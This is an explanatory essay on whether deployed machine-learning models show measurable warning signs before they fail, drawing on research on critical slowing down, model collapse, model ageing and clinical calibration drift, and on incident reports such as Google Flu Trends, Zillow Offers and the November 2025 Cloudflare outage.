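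Newer detectors can extract more information from short, noisy records. Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, trained a neural network on about 3.7 million simulated tasks. Across their test systems, it detected approaching transitions earlier and more accurately on average than the classical indicators. However, even a better detector can't warn of a transition that has no precursor.

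### Which machine learning systems have a restoring force

A frozen model, whose parameters stay fixed after release, has no restoring force of its own. If a fraud model receives unusual payments on Monday and normal ones on Tuesday, its performance recovers on Tuesday because Monday's payments did not change the model. Its accuracy may still fluctuate more, or more slowly, but those fluctuations come from the customers, fraudsters and pipelines around it. A market near its own tipping point could therefore produce a warning signal in the model's metrics, but the model's approach to a performance limit could not.

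The computers that run the model, by contrast, recover more slowly from interruptions as they near capacity. Suppose they can handle 100 requests a second and a brief interruption leaves 1,000 requests waiting. The backlog clears in 20 seconds if 50 new requests arrive each second, but takes 200 seconds if 95 arrive. An operator who measures how long latency takes to return to normal after small interruptions could therefore get advance notice of an overload.

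Regular retraining also creates a restoring force. If each retraining on fresh labels removes 60% of the model's excess error while new random errors keep coming in, the excess error has an autocorrelation of 0.4 from one version to the next. If labels become scarcer or worse and each retraining removes only 10%, the autocorrelation rises to 0.9 and the variance more than quadruples. This is critical slowing down, but it unfolds from one retraining to the next, so a team that retrains monthly would need two and a half years to collect 30 observations, however often it measured accuracy in between.

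The restoring force can vanish if the model influences its own training data. If a team labels every payment that the fraud model blocked as fraud, then retrains on those labels, the next model will be more confident in the same mistakes. Fresh labels can still correct the error if each version passes on only part of what it inherited, but if each version passes on more than it inherited, the error keeps growing.

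### Models trained on their own outputs

Language models can enter a similar loop when developers train them on text that earlier models wrote. The result, known as model collapse, is a loss of diversity over successive generations. Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, argue that this kind of failure comes without warning. They represent a model as a list of probabilities P(s), one for each of N possible outputs, and each generation of retraining replaces them with

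P′(s) = (1 − β) P(s)^α / Σ P(s)^α + β/N.

The exponent α is the strength of the feedback, and β is the share of fresh data. When α is above 1, the feedback makes common outputs more common and rare ones rarer. When α exceeds 1/(1 − β), the state in which all outputs are equally likely becomes unstable, and the model jumps to a distant state in which one output dominates. Truong and Truong infer from this jump that variance and autocorrelation give no early warning.

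Their own proof suggests the opposite. Near the balanced state, each retraining multiplies a small deviation by (1 − β)α, which equals α divided by its threshold value. A deviation therefore halves in one generation when α is at 50% of its threshold, in about seven at 90%, and in about 69 at 99%. Recovery slows as α approaches the threshold, as in critical slowing down.

Systems can recover more slowly from disturbances before discontinuous transitions as well as continuous ones. A fold bifurcation ends in a jump, but Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes explain that recovery time grows without limit as the old state reaches the edge of its stability. *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues, 2022) supports this with experiments on simulated magnets, in which a neural network detected discontinuous transitions almost 150 time steps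 ahead with an F1 score above 0.95. The network had trained on the same kind of simulation, though, and its results on abrupt shifts in climate models ranged from very good to worse than guessing.

Even when the final state jumps at the threshold, the system can also approach that state gradually. Suppose there are 50 possible outputs, no fresh data and α = 1.2, which is above the threshold. If one output starts with a 3% share and the other 49 split the rest equally, its share under the formula is 5% after five generations, 21% after ten and 81% after 14. Measuring the most common output's share in each generation would reveal the rise well before that output took over. Truong and Truong also find that collapse takes longest just past the threshold.

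The formula also represents a language model only crudely. It assumes that every output is equally common in fresh data, unlike in real text, and its neural network test used a tiny network with a vocabulary of 50 tokens. In the theoretical model, collapse is hard to reverse: once one output dominates, bringing the feedback back to just below the threshold does not restore diversity. An operator of such a loop therefore has good reason to track diversity from the first generation and to act on small declines. Truong and Truong also cite work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues in which keeping real data alongside the synthetic data prevented collapse.

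### Five failure mechanisms

The theory covers each of the main ways a deployed model can fail, but critical slowing down is relevant to only some of them. When a frozen model drifts slowly past a limit, the natural precursor is a falling average. Failures that begin with a single event, such as a renamed field, have no precursor.

| Mechanism | Example | Does theory predict a precursor? |
|---|---|---|
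| Slow drift over a threshold | Fraud scores sink gradually until payments pass the blocking limit | Yes, a decline in the underlying score. Slower recovery is not expected in a frozen model |
| Outside shock | Criminals begin a mass test of stolen cards | No |
| Operator change | A team releases a faulty version to everyone at once | No. A staged rollout can reveal the fault early, but only after the change has begun |
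| Pipeline fault | Another team renames a field and the model receives blanks | No, if the fault is sudden. Yes, if it grows, as when the share of missing values climbs for weeks |
| Feedback loop | A model retrains on its own outputs or on labels that its decisions have distorted | Sometimes. Recovery slows if the feedback strengthens gradually, and errors or lost diversity build up once it is past the threshold. Strong feedback may leave too few generations to react |

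## What studies of ageing models found

Theory predicts a visible decline most clearly for slow drift, which researchers can study using only dated records. They train a model on old data, leave it unchanged and test it on newer data. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) published what they describe as the first analysis of "AI aging", *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, which is the source of the 91% figure that Snowflake cites.

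### 20,000 simulated deployments

Vela and colleagues assembled 32 datasets: two on the weather in Basel, four on waiting times at a hospital's outpatient facilities, 15 on departure delays at US airports and 11 on the daily closing prices of stocks. They tested four standard types of model on each dataset, which gave 128 pairs of model and dataset. The types were ridge regression, a linear method that discourages large coefficients; random forests and gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees; and neural networks. Every model predicted a quantity, such as the next day's temperature, rather than sorting cases into categories as a fraud model does.

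Each simulated deployment started on a random date t₀. The researchers trained a model on the preceding year of data, measured its error at t₀ and measured it again on data from dT days later, where dT is the model's age. The relative error is

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. A relative error of 1 means that the model is as accurate as when it was new, and 2 means that its squared error has doubled. After 20,000 simulations with random dates and ages, Vela and colleagues plotted error against age for each pair. They drew three curves through the points: the median, the 25th percentile for the better cases and the 75th for the worse ones.

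Models degraded with age in 91% of the 128 pairs, or about 116. The study gives no minimum rise in error that counted as degradation, so the 91% may include small increases.

Vela and colleagues chose datasets in which the predicted quantity never changed abruptly. They reasoned that anyone would expect a model to suffer when its data jumps, whereas users get no hint of a decline when the data is steady. This is a sensible way to show that models age, but it excludes most of the outside shocks and pipeline faults that cause abrupt failures. The result therefore provides little evidence about how often a decline precedes an abrupt failure.

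### Gradual and explosive ageing

In the gradual pattern, error grows at most linearly and sometimes falls. This group includes models that barely aged. For several years, a ridge regression on the Basel weather data stayed about as accurate as on its first day, despite the changing seasons.

In the explosive pattern, error stays low for a long time and then climbs steeply. A neural network on the same weather data was accurate for a year before it began to break down. Both models had the same training and test data, so a change in the weather cannot by itself explain why only one failed. Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing depends on how stable a particular model is on particular data. They add that a different training period, different settings or even a different random seed can change how a model ages. For instance, the errors of a network trained on only three months of weather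 varied more with the seasons, and peaked higher, than those of a network trained on a full year.

The network stayed accurate for about a year before it failed, and at eleven months neither its median error nor the data showed any sign of the coming failure. Slow decline is a poor warning if many models behave like this, though it may be a good one if few do. Vela and colleagues don't report how many of the 128 pairs followed each pattern.

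The curves are also hard to read as the history of any one model, because each point is a separate model tested at a single age. Suddenly failing models could produce similar curves if each kept its initial error until a random day in its first two years, when the error quadrupled at once. No model would decline gradually, but the average relative error would climb in a straight line from 1 to 4 over the two years. The median would stay at 1 for a year and then jump to 4, when half of the models had failed. The 75th percentile would jump after six months and the 25th after 18, so the gap between them would open and later close.

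Sudden failures at random ages can therefore produce a gradual curve, an explosive curve or a growing spread, depending on the statistic plotted. Real models on steady data may well not fail this way, but the 91% figure does not rule it out. Only a study that follows the same model over time can show whether a slow decline came before the failure.

### Could growing variability serve as a warning?

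In the third pattern Vela and colleagues found, the median error stays fairly low as models age, but the gap between the better and worse cases widens, so some old models make large errors.

The spread in these charts is the variation in error between many deployments of the same age. It resembles the rising variance that theory predicts near some tipping points, but the theory describes how one system fluctuates over time. An operator with one fraud model has only one deployment, and its error might be steady at either a good or a bad level.

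A team could still use the spread for planning by simulating deployments on its own past data, finding the age at which bad outcomes become common and retraining before then. Vela and colleagues make a similar calculation for two datasets, estimating the probability that a model's error is still less than double its starting value at each age. The probability fell with age, at rates that differed between models and datasets, and it was not always high even for young models. These probabilities describe deployments as a group and don't predict when a particular model's error will double.

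An operator with many similar models, such as one for each airport, could also track how widely their performance varies. If the spread widened, some models would already have got worse. It would be too late to warn of those failures, but the team might then check the other models.

### Calibration moved first in hospital systems

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) used real deployments rather than simulations, following four systems at one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months each, with about 1.8 million predictions in total. System A predicts whether a hospital patient will need intensive care within 24 hours. System B predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. System C supports diagnosis in specialist clinics, and System D uses scans to estimate the risk of a bad outcome within 30 days. Nobody changed the models or their decision thresholds during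 the study.

Kopanitsa measures calibration mainly by its slope. To find it, an analyst fits the equation

logit(observed risk) = a + b · logit(predicted risk),

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) and b is the slope, ideally 1. As *Perioperative risk scores* explains, a slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71 and a = 0, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have a real risk of about 83%, and those with a predicted risk of 1% have a real risk of about 4%.

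| System | Calibration slope: before release, first six months, later | AUROC: before release, first six months, later |
|---|---|---|
| A (intensive care) | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 |
| B (sepsis) | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 |
| C (diagnosis) | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 |
| D (scans) | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 |

In System A, the calibration slope fell by 0.13 in the first six months and AUROC by 0.01. The two measures have different scales, so it is fairer to divide each change by its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Based on Kopanitsa's confidence intervals, the slope fell by about 3.5 standard errors and AUROC by about one. Calibration had clearly changed, but the change in ranking could have been noise. A team that plotted only AUROC would have noticed the problem months later.

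System D is an exception. In the first six months, its AUROC fell by about two standard errors and its calibration slope by slightly less than two, so calibration gave no earlier warning than AUROC.

Calibration can change while AUROC does not, as in the example of tripled fraud. *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing* (2026) proves that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the scores' order.

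AUROC can also collapse while predictions remain correct on average. If a fault blanked every input and System A gave each patient the average risk of about 9%, its average prediction would still be right, but its scores would no longer separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, and its AUROC would be 0.5. Calibration is therefore useful alongside AUROC but a poor substitute for it.

Older records show the same order of events. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes several models built on US veterans' hospital records from 2003 to predict kidney injury. Through 2012, the models ranked patients about as well as before, with an AUROC of around 0.75, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, drifted further. In Great Britain and Ireland, it predicted a death rate of 5.6% in 2001, when the actual rate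 was 4.1%. By 2011 it predicted 7.6% and the actual rate was 2.8%, so its prediction had risen from about 1.4 times the actual rate to 2.7 times.

A more recent paper, *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, tested an unchanged 2016 model of severe tooth loss on US survey data up to 2024. AUROC fell slightly, from 0.864 to 0.850, while the ratio of observed to predicted cases fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

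Calibration is therefore a good early sign of slow decline, at least in medicine, where most of the evidence comes from. These records don't show whether it also changes before a sudden failure. Calibration also can't be measured until labels arrive, which took from a day to eight weeks in Kopanitsa's systems.

### Missing and late inputs

Kopanitsa also tracked two signals that don't require labels: the share of inputs missing at prediction time, and data latency, the delay before data reaches the model. Both increased during deployment. In Systems A and B, the missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and records that staff had not yet completed.

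Missing inputs and latency were more closely associated with falling calibration than changes in the patient population were. In System A, the standardized regression coefficient, which is zero when there is no association, was −0.42 for missing inputs and −0.35 for latency, compared with −0.05 for patient demographics. Both negative associations held in all 12 versions of the regression that Kopanitsa tried, and when any one of the four systems was left out.

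It is less clear how much warning the signals gave. Kopanitsa reports that they changed before or alongside calibration, but does not give a typical lead time or say how often they rose when calibration did not fall. Each system also has at most 24 monthly observations, and over such a period two quantities that both drift steadily will be correlated whether or not one affects the other. The pooled regression allows for a common trend over time, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. An operator has good reason to plot missing inputs, but cannot tell from this study how many weeks' warning the plot would give.

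*From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) tests a model that flags customers of a mobile phone operator who are likely to leave. In the second of three evaluation windows, the share of flags that were correct fell sharply, although the threshold for flagging had not changed and the model still caught nearly as many of the customers who left. Neither the share of missing values nor a standard index of change in the inputs explained the fall, so a team that relied on those two proxy signals would have had no reason to expect it.

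### Why the hospital study cannot settle the question

Kopanitsa observed gradual performance declines in all four hospital systems and no abrupt failures. Coverage can't be calculated without failures, and precision was zero out of four declines. But four cases are very few. Even if half of all such declines ended in abrupt failure, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing none in four cases.

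The selection of systems matters more, because Kopanitsa excluded any system that its operators had retrained, given a new threshold or put to a different use, to separate ageing from deliberate changes. A hospital whose model suddenly failed would probably do one of those things or switch the model off, so the exclusions may have removed the cases that would show whether gradual decline comes before sudden failure. Monthly figures can also hide a short failure, since losing all inputs for a day would affect only about 3% of the month's predictions.

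*Emerging algorithmic bias* tracked three models of surgical risk from 2014 to 2023, using a monitoring procedure that triggered an update whenever calibration had drifted too far. The procedure updated the models 12 times, and eight of those updates came in either 2014, when the evaluation began, or 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Twelve is a small number, but steady ageing would probably have spread the updates more evenly.

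The updates stabilized calibration in the models for deaths and pneumonia but did not restore their accuracy. Recalibrating whenever calibration drifts therefore removes an early signal of decline, and a model can appear sound while it gets worse in other ways.

### Gradual and sudden decline at a bank

*Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch bank ING, includes examples of both gradual and abrupt decline. It examined 16 models that forecast how much processor capacity and memory eight servers would need over the next two weeks, with one model for each server's processor and one for its memory. The data covered about nine months. As a baseline, the researchers trained each model on the first weeks of data and never retrained it.

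Most of the processor forecasts kept roughly their original accuracy, with small fluctuations. Five of the eight memory forecasts got worse gradually. The other three and two of the processor forecasts got worse suddenly. One of those two processor forecasts became much less accurate in its first weeks, then recovered without retraining because the server's workload had returned to its earlier pattern.

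The five gradual declines and the five sudden failures occurred on different servers. At face value, no gradual decline ended in a sudden failure, so coverage and precision would both be zero out of five.

This is weak evidence. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues described the patterns from charts and were not looking for precursors, so they may have missed a slight decline before a jump. They also set no limit of acceptable error, so some of the jumps might not count as failures. The five sudden cases came from only three servers. Still, this is the result one would expect if slow and sudden declines have separate causes, such as growing use of a service on one server and a software update on another.

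### Malware detectors, portraits and agents

Malware changes faster than most of the data in these studies because its developers try to evade detection. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on Android apps from 2013 and tested them on apps from later years, up to 2025. The F1 score of one typical detector, which examined each app's files without running the app, fell from 0.92 on apps from 2014 to 0.40 on those from 2016 and 2017, and to 0.36 on those from 2018 to 2025.

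The detector failed, but the data can't show how quickly. Kamol and colleagues grouped the test apps by year, and the benchmark leaves out 2015 because too few valid apps were available, so a detector that got slightly worse every week would produce the same figures as one that collapsed overnight. AUROC fell much less, from 0.98 to 0.82, and then recovered to 0.84. Some of the decline therefore probably came from scores shifting relative to a fixed threshold, while the detector could still rank many malicious apps above harmless ones.

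Models also age at different speeds on the same data. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained image classifiers to tell whether American yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013 show a male or a female student. One of the best was a convolutional network, which looks for small local patterns anywhere in an image. It was 92.8% accurate on its training period and lost 13.9 points on later years. A simple network started at 69.3% and lost 7.1 points. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the most accurate models often decay fastest because the details they rely on, such as those around the eyes, are specific to their period.

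Part of that difference arises because the simple network started with a smaller advantage over guessing, which would be right about half the time. The convolutional network lost 32% of its advantage, and the simple one lost 37%. The broader conclusion has some support from product reviews, where the models that fitted the training period best also got worse fastest. On abstracts of scientific papers, most types of model declined by similar, small amounts.

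An operator therefore cannot tell from a high score before release whether a model will age slowly or smoothly. Holzinger and Colletti's curves slope downward steadily, but each one averages over models from many training years, which could hide sudden drops.

Ageing can occur even if neither the model nor the world changes. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tests language-model agents that keep notes from one session to the next. Their parameters stay fixed, but their notes become less reliable as the agents compress and revise them. The agents' replies can remain well-formed while this happens, so a monitor that checks only the form of the output would miss the decline. The timelines in the tests were artificial, and agents may age at a different rate in real use.

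### A study that could measure coverage and precision

A direct test would follow every model in a large group from the day of its release, including those that operators later retrain, repair or withdraw. Before starting, the researchers would set the limit of acceptable performance, the measurement interval, the definition of a decline and how far back from each failure to look for one. They would log every decline when it was detected and date every failure from unsmoothed figures. They could then replace the four invented counts in the table that defines coverage and precision with real ones.

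Successful interventions are a problem because the failures they prevent never appear in the data. One solution is to run an unrepaired copy of each model in the background, giving it the live inputs but not acting on its predictions. The copy would show what might have happened without the repair, but it could not fully reproduce failures caused by a model's influence on its own data. Google's disk-drive study largely avoided the problem of prevented failures because its technicians did not act on the health signals.

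The study would need 59 independent failures to show with 95% confidence that coverage is above 95%, even if every observed failure followed a decline. At the invented table's rate of one failure per 50 model-months, that would take 2,950 model-months, or about 123 models observed for two years. Kopanitsa's four systems contributed at most 96 model-months, and at the same failure rate, a study of that size would have at least a one in seven chance of recording no abrupt failures.

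The 59 failures would also have to be independent. Ten models that fail because of one broken pipeline provide little more information than a single failure. Coverage probably also differs between slow drift, pipeline faults and faulty releases, so estimating it for each cause would require a separate set of failures. Few operators run enough models to collect these alone, so several would probably have to pool their records.

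## What incident reports show about predictive models and their pipelines

Until someone runs such a study, most of the evidence on abrupt failures in deployed models comes from incident reports. A good report includes enough dates to work out the lead time: when something changed, when a sign of trouble first became measurable, when anyone noticed and when the damage occurred. Few reports include all four dates, and one of the best-documented cases is more than a decade old.

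### A year of overestimates at Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used people's web searches to estimate how much flu was circulating in the United States. It launched in November 2008. Its website closed in August 2015 (Price, 2015, in *Big Data*). The model estimated the share of doctor visits in which patients report flu-like symptoms, a figure the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes weekly. The CDC's figures arrive one to two weeks late, while Google's estimates took about a day (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013, *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*). Google could therefore have checked every estimate against the CDC's figure within about two weeks and measured the model's error all year round.

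In January 2013 the estimates went badly wrong. *Google Disease Trends*, Google's own account by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, gives the weekly figures.

| Week starting | CDC figure | Google's estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 23, 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 30% |
| December 30, 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 85% |
| January 6, 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 133% |
| January 13, 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 134% |
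| January 20, 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 123% |

If the limit of acceptable performance is an estimate twice the CDC's figure, the model crossed it in the week of January 6. Its overestimate had more than quadrupled in two weeks, so this counts as an abrupt failure.

Google Flu Trends had been wrong for much longer. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) found that the model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 21, 2011 to September 1, 2013, and by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season. The paper doesn't say whether this bias grew gradually or appeared all at once.

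They also chose the starting date after they knew the outcome, which a monitor running at the time could not have done. But only eight of the 108 weekly estimates were not too high, so at least 44 of the first 52 were too high. An unbiased model overestimates about half the time. If the weeks were independent, it would produce 44 or more overestimates in 52 weeks about once in five million tries. In fact, one week's error helped to predict the next, so the evidence was weaker than that. Still, a model that overestimates for most of a year needs correcting whatever the reason. Even with a two-week wait for the CDC's figures, an alarm based on this count could have gone off by early September 2012, 18 weeks before the failure.

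An earlier sign was the model's error in dating the start of the flu season. Olson and colleagues calculated an epidemic threshold and found that Google's estimates crossed it eight weeks before the CDC's figures did in the 2011–12 season, after crossing it one week late the season before. The CDC's figures passed the threshold in late February 2012, so the eight-week error was measurable by March, ten months before the failure. Google had reason to worry that spring because, according to Copeland and colleagues, it judged accuracy primarily by the start and peak of the season and only secondarily by the number of cases.

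Google reviewed the model after every season but made no changes after 2009 because the model seemed to be doing well. The model's largest error before the 2012–13 season was 1.13 percentage points, in the first week of January 2012, when Google estimated 2.86% and the CDC reported 1.74%. The estimate was 64% too high, and the error in points was small only because the season was mild. The same relative error in the last full week of 2012 would have come to 3.9 points.

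The problem was even harder to detect from correlation. Olson and colleagues measured correlation with R², which shows how closely two series rise and fall together, regardless of their size. For the national estimates, R² rose from 0.88 in 2011–12 to 0.90 in 2012–13, the season when the model failed. Comparing the model with a simple alternative would have been more useful. Lazer and colleagues found that three-week-old CDC data were a better guide to current flu levels than Google's estimates.

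Google also had automatic detectors for sudden surges in searches. Its engineers had built them for surges of three to seven days because they knew that most surges caused by news coverage lasted that long. In the winter of 2012–13, the extra searches lasted all season.

An outsider could see the failure almost at once. Winstein (2013), in *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity*, plotted the two series using data available on January 26 and found a gap of 6.3 points for the week ending January 19. *Nature* reported the error in February.

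### Would an earlier repair have worked?

Google later refitted the same kind of model to data from 2003 to 2012, which lowered the estimate for the worst week from 10.56% to 8.21%. The CDC's figure was 4.52%, so routine retraining would have removed about 39% of the error and left an estimate that was still 82% too high. Elastic net, another regression method, lowered the estimate to 5.82%, but Google tried it only after learning what had gone wrong.

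Lazer and colleagues had more success with a repair that combined Google's estimates with older CDC figures and the model's own recent errors. It reduced the average error from 0.486 to 0.232 percentage points. The repair works because the model's errors were persistent, and those errors should have raised an alarm.

Copeland and colleagues attribute the overestimates to heavy news coverage, which led worried people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues reply that one winter's news cannot explain overestimates that lasted more than two years, and they suspect changes to Google's search engine. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both features could increase flu searches without any increase in flu.

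Those features can explain a standing bias, but they had been in place for most of a year by January 2013 and don't explain why the error jumped in two weeks. Both explanations may well be partly right. If so, the long run of overestimates preceded the failure but was not its only cause, and fixing the bias would have made the January 2013 failure less severe without preventing it. The retraining test is consistent with this.

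### Zillow's losses and Zillow's model

People often cite Zillow Offers as another example of a model that decayed until it failed. Zillow, an American property-listing company, used the service to buy, renovate and resell homes. On November 2, 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the service. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated".

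Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032. It lost about $304 million because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. For 2021, Zillow reported a loss of $650 million in its homes business, before interest, tax and certain other costs. The fourth quarter accounted for $206 million of this, which leaves $444 million for the first nine months. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) puts the third-quarter loss at more than $380 million. If this figure uses the same measure as Zillow's, about 86% of the nine-month loss came in the third quarter.

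Zillow's write-down looks like an abrupt failure, but the accounts would look much the same if the model had been getting worse for months. When Zillow overpaid for a home, it recorded no loss until it resold the home or lowered its value in the accounts. Zillow was buying more than three homes for every one it sold, so most of its recent pricing decisions did not yet have a label. When the company lowered the values, mistakes from different months appeared in the accounts together.

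It isn't clear that the model had declined. A judge's order in the shareholder lawsuit *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024) sets out the plaintiffs' allegations. Zillow had fallen behind its competitors by early 2021 and launched a program called Project Ketchup to buy homes faster. Under the program, purchasing managers allegedly raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%.

Additions of that size by managers could have caused a large part of the loss even if every price from the algorithm had been right. Just before the closure, Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so a 7% addition would be $28,000 per home. The $304 million, spread over the homes bought in the third quarter, is about $31,000 per home. The two figures are only roughly comparable, and 7% was the maximum addition.

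The first public sign of trouble at Zillow Offers came in October 2021, when the company stopped signing new contracts to buy homes and blamed a backlog of renovations, not prices, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). The closure followed within weeks. To find out whether the model declined first, we would need the gap between predicted and actual sale prices for each month of 2021. The company's results include only dollar amounts, so Zillow Offers cannot be counted for or against the claim that slow decline comes first.

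### When a pandemic changes the data

Google Flu Trends had failed once before, with the model that the 2009 version replaced. That earlier model had been in public use for less than six months when a new strain of H1N1 flu reached the United States. Health officials identified an outbreak in Queens, New York, in late April 2009, and doctor visits for flu-like illness jumped across much of the country in the week ending May 2.

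Google's flu estimates hardly moved. Olson and colleagues found that the model's estimate of flu-like illness above the normal level for the season was only 3% of the excess in the CDC's data. In New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, 4.9% of doctor visits in the peak week were for flu-like illness, but the model estimated 1.4%. Google replaced the model in September.

The model had shown no clear decline before it failed. In the year before the pandemic, its estimates followed the CDC's figures closely, with an R² of at least 0.75. Health officials noticed the mismatch soon after the virus spread, but the model had already failed by then, so the lead time was zero.

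Google Flu Trends had a weakness from the beginning. Google had searched 50 million terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points, so some terms were likely to match by coincidence. Lazer and colleagues note that the developers had to remove terms about high school basketball, which is played in the flu season. They call the model "part flu detector, part winter detector". As long as flu came in winter, it was impossible to tell which of these the model was detecting, so the weakness did no visible harm until flu arrived in spring.

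Even after the event, the wrong metric could make the Google Flu Trends model look sound. Its national R² was 0.91 during the spring wave. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by researchers at Google and the CDC, evaluated the model using correlation and average error. Olson and colleagues quote the study's conclusion that the model had "performed well prior to and during" the pandemic.

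Accounts of models failing suddenly during the COVID-19 pandemic are common but often vague. Rootly, which sells incident-management software, describes teams whose models failed although nobody had changed the code and no dashboard showed a problem. The account names no companies and gives no measurements, so it is weak evidence of how often this happened.

The account is still plausible. Huyen (2022) uses San Francisco house prices as an example in *Machine Learning Systems Design*, a set of Stanford lecture slides. When the pandemic began, people left the city and the same houses were suddenly worth less. This is pure concept drift, which can happen within days, and a dashboard that tracks only the inputs, such as floor area and number of bedrooms, would show nothing unusual.

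The surgical-risk models described earlier offer indirect support, since their monitor triggered an unusual number of updates in 2014 and 2020. But those updates responded to a change in calibration and don't show that there was any warning beforehand. The useful warning in early 2020 came from news of the virus, which had circulated since January. A team that asked how a lockdown would affect its data could have prepared for one, but no trend in its model's accuracy would have prompted that question.

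### What broke in a large Google pipeline

Famous incidents are a poor guide to what usually goes wrong. In *How ML Breaks*, Google engineers Papasian and Underwood (2020) examined more ordinary outages, from one of the company's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines, which trains models continuously. They classified the outages by whether the cause was specific to machine learning and by whether it came from the pipeline being a distributed system, one that runs on many computers at once. Most of the outages were not specific to machine learning, and distribution was a more common cause than machine learning.

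The exact counts come from other people's slides and differ somewhat. Huyen reports that 60 of 96 failures were unrelated to machine learning, which leaves 36, or 37.5%. In *Demystifying ML in Production*, McGlohon (2021), another Google engineer, classifies 30% as inherent to machine learning and 40% as inherent to distributed systems. The difference may come from how each treated outages with mixed or unclear causes.

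McGlohon lists the usual causes as inadequately tested releases, overloaded computers and unexpected interactions between systems. Overload can produce warning signs before it causes a failure, but a faulty release does not. The review sorted outages by cause and did not record whether a decline came first, so coverage cannot be calculated from it. As a rough guide, if a decline came before every outage specific to machine learning and before none of the others, coverage would be between 30% and 38%. The figure would be higher if some overloads built up slowly, and lower if some data faults were sudden.

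McGlohon also describes a sequence in which abrupt failure comes before gradual degradation. Something in the pipeline breaks, and new models stop reaching users. The old model keeps running on data that is less and less like its training data, so its predictions slowly get worse. An operator who treats this decline as a warning of a future failure has misread it, because the pipeline has already broken.

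In the better case, a developer notices a chart showing poor quality before many users are affected and makes a manual correction. However, Underwood (2021) says in *Nothing to Recommend It* that model quality is so hard to monitor that "many incidents are detected first in public". Underwood's example is an invented online yarn shop, where customers complain of odd search results for several days and revenue falls before an engineer starts to investigate. The model is working properly, but the weather has turned warm, customers want lighter yarn, and the shop's best supplier has run out of it.

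Predicting individual outages from past ones has also proved difficult. *Forecasting Extreme Production Outages in Agile Big Data and Machine Learning Services*, a Google paper based on three years of incident records, explains that engineers constantly add and remove defects and that releases themselves cause outages. It therefore models the total number of outages over time. Google's disk-drive study likewise found that failures were easier to forecast across a fleet than in individual drives.

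### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. One of its services uses a machine learning model to give every request a bot score, which website owners can use to block automated visitors. A feature file lists the characteristics the model uses. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network, because bot operators change their tactics quickly.

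In its postmortem, Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC on November 18. The program that builds the feature file queried the database for a list of columns without specifying a set of tables. The change made this query return columns from two sets instead of one, so the file listed many features more than once. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software that loaded the file accepted at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit, the software crashed, and visitors to Cloudflare's customers' sites got error pages.

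The server error rate was normal until the outage began. The postmortem gives two starting times for the outage, 11:20 in the text and 11:28 in the timeline, so the fault had existed for either 15 or 23 minutes by then. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, 3 to 11 minutes after the outage began. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and Cloudflare had restored every service by 17:06.

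A chart of the number of features would have given no earlier notice, because the file had always been the same size and had not grown slowly toward the limit of 200. The first oversized file was the only warning available. Even an alarm at 11:05 would have left at most 23 minutes to respond, and the main repair took three hours from detection.

Engineers spent most of those three hours on diagnosis. Cloudflare was applying the permission change to its database cluster in stages, so each new file could be good or bad depending on which part of the cluster had produced it. As a result, the network crashed, recovered and crashed again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially after the company's status page, which runs on separate computers, went down by coincidence. At 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the cause, and they restored most traffic in less than an hour. An alarm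 that identified the file would probably have saved more time than one that only came earlier.

The staged rollout gave no protection, because Cloudflare staged the permission change but not the files that depended on it. If a tenth of the cluster had the new permissions, about one file in ten would be bad, but each bad file would still go to the entire network. An automatic check that rejected oversized files could have prevented the outage. Cloudflare has since said it will check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users.

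Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its software. Those still on the old version saw no error pages, but every request received a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots turned away large numbers of genuine visitors. An operator who tracked only error rates would have missed this failure, while one who also tracked bot scores would have seen it immediately, but not in advance.

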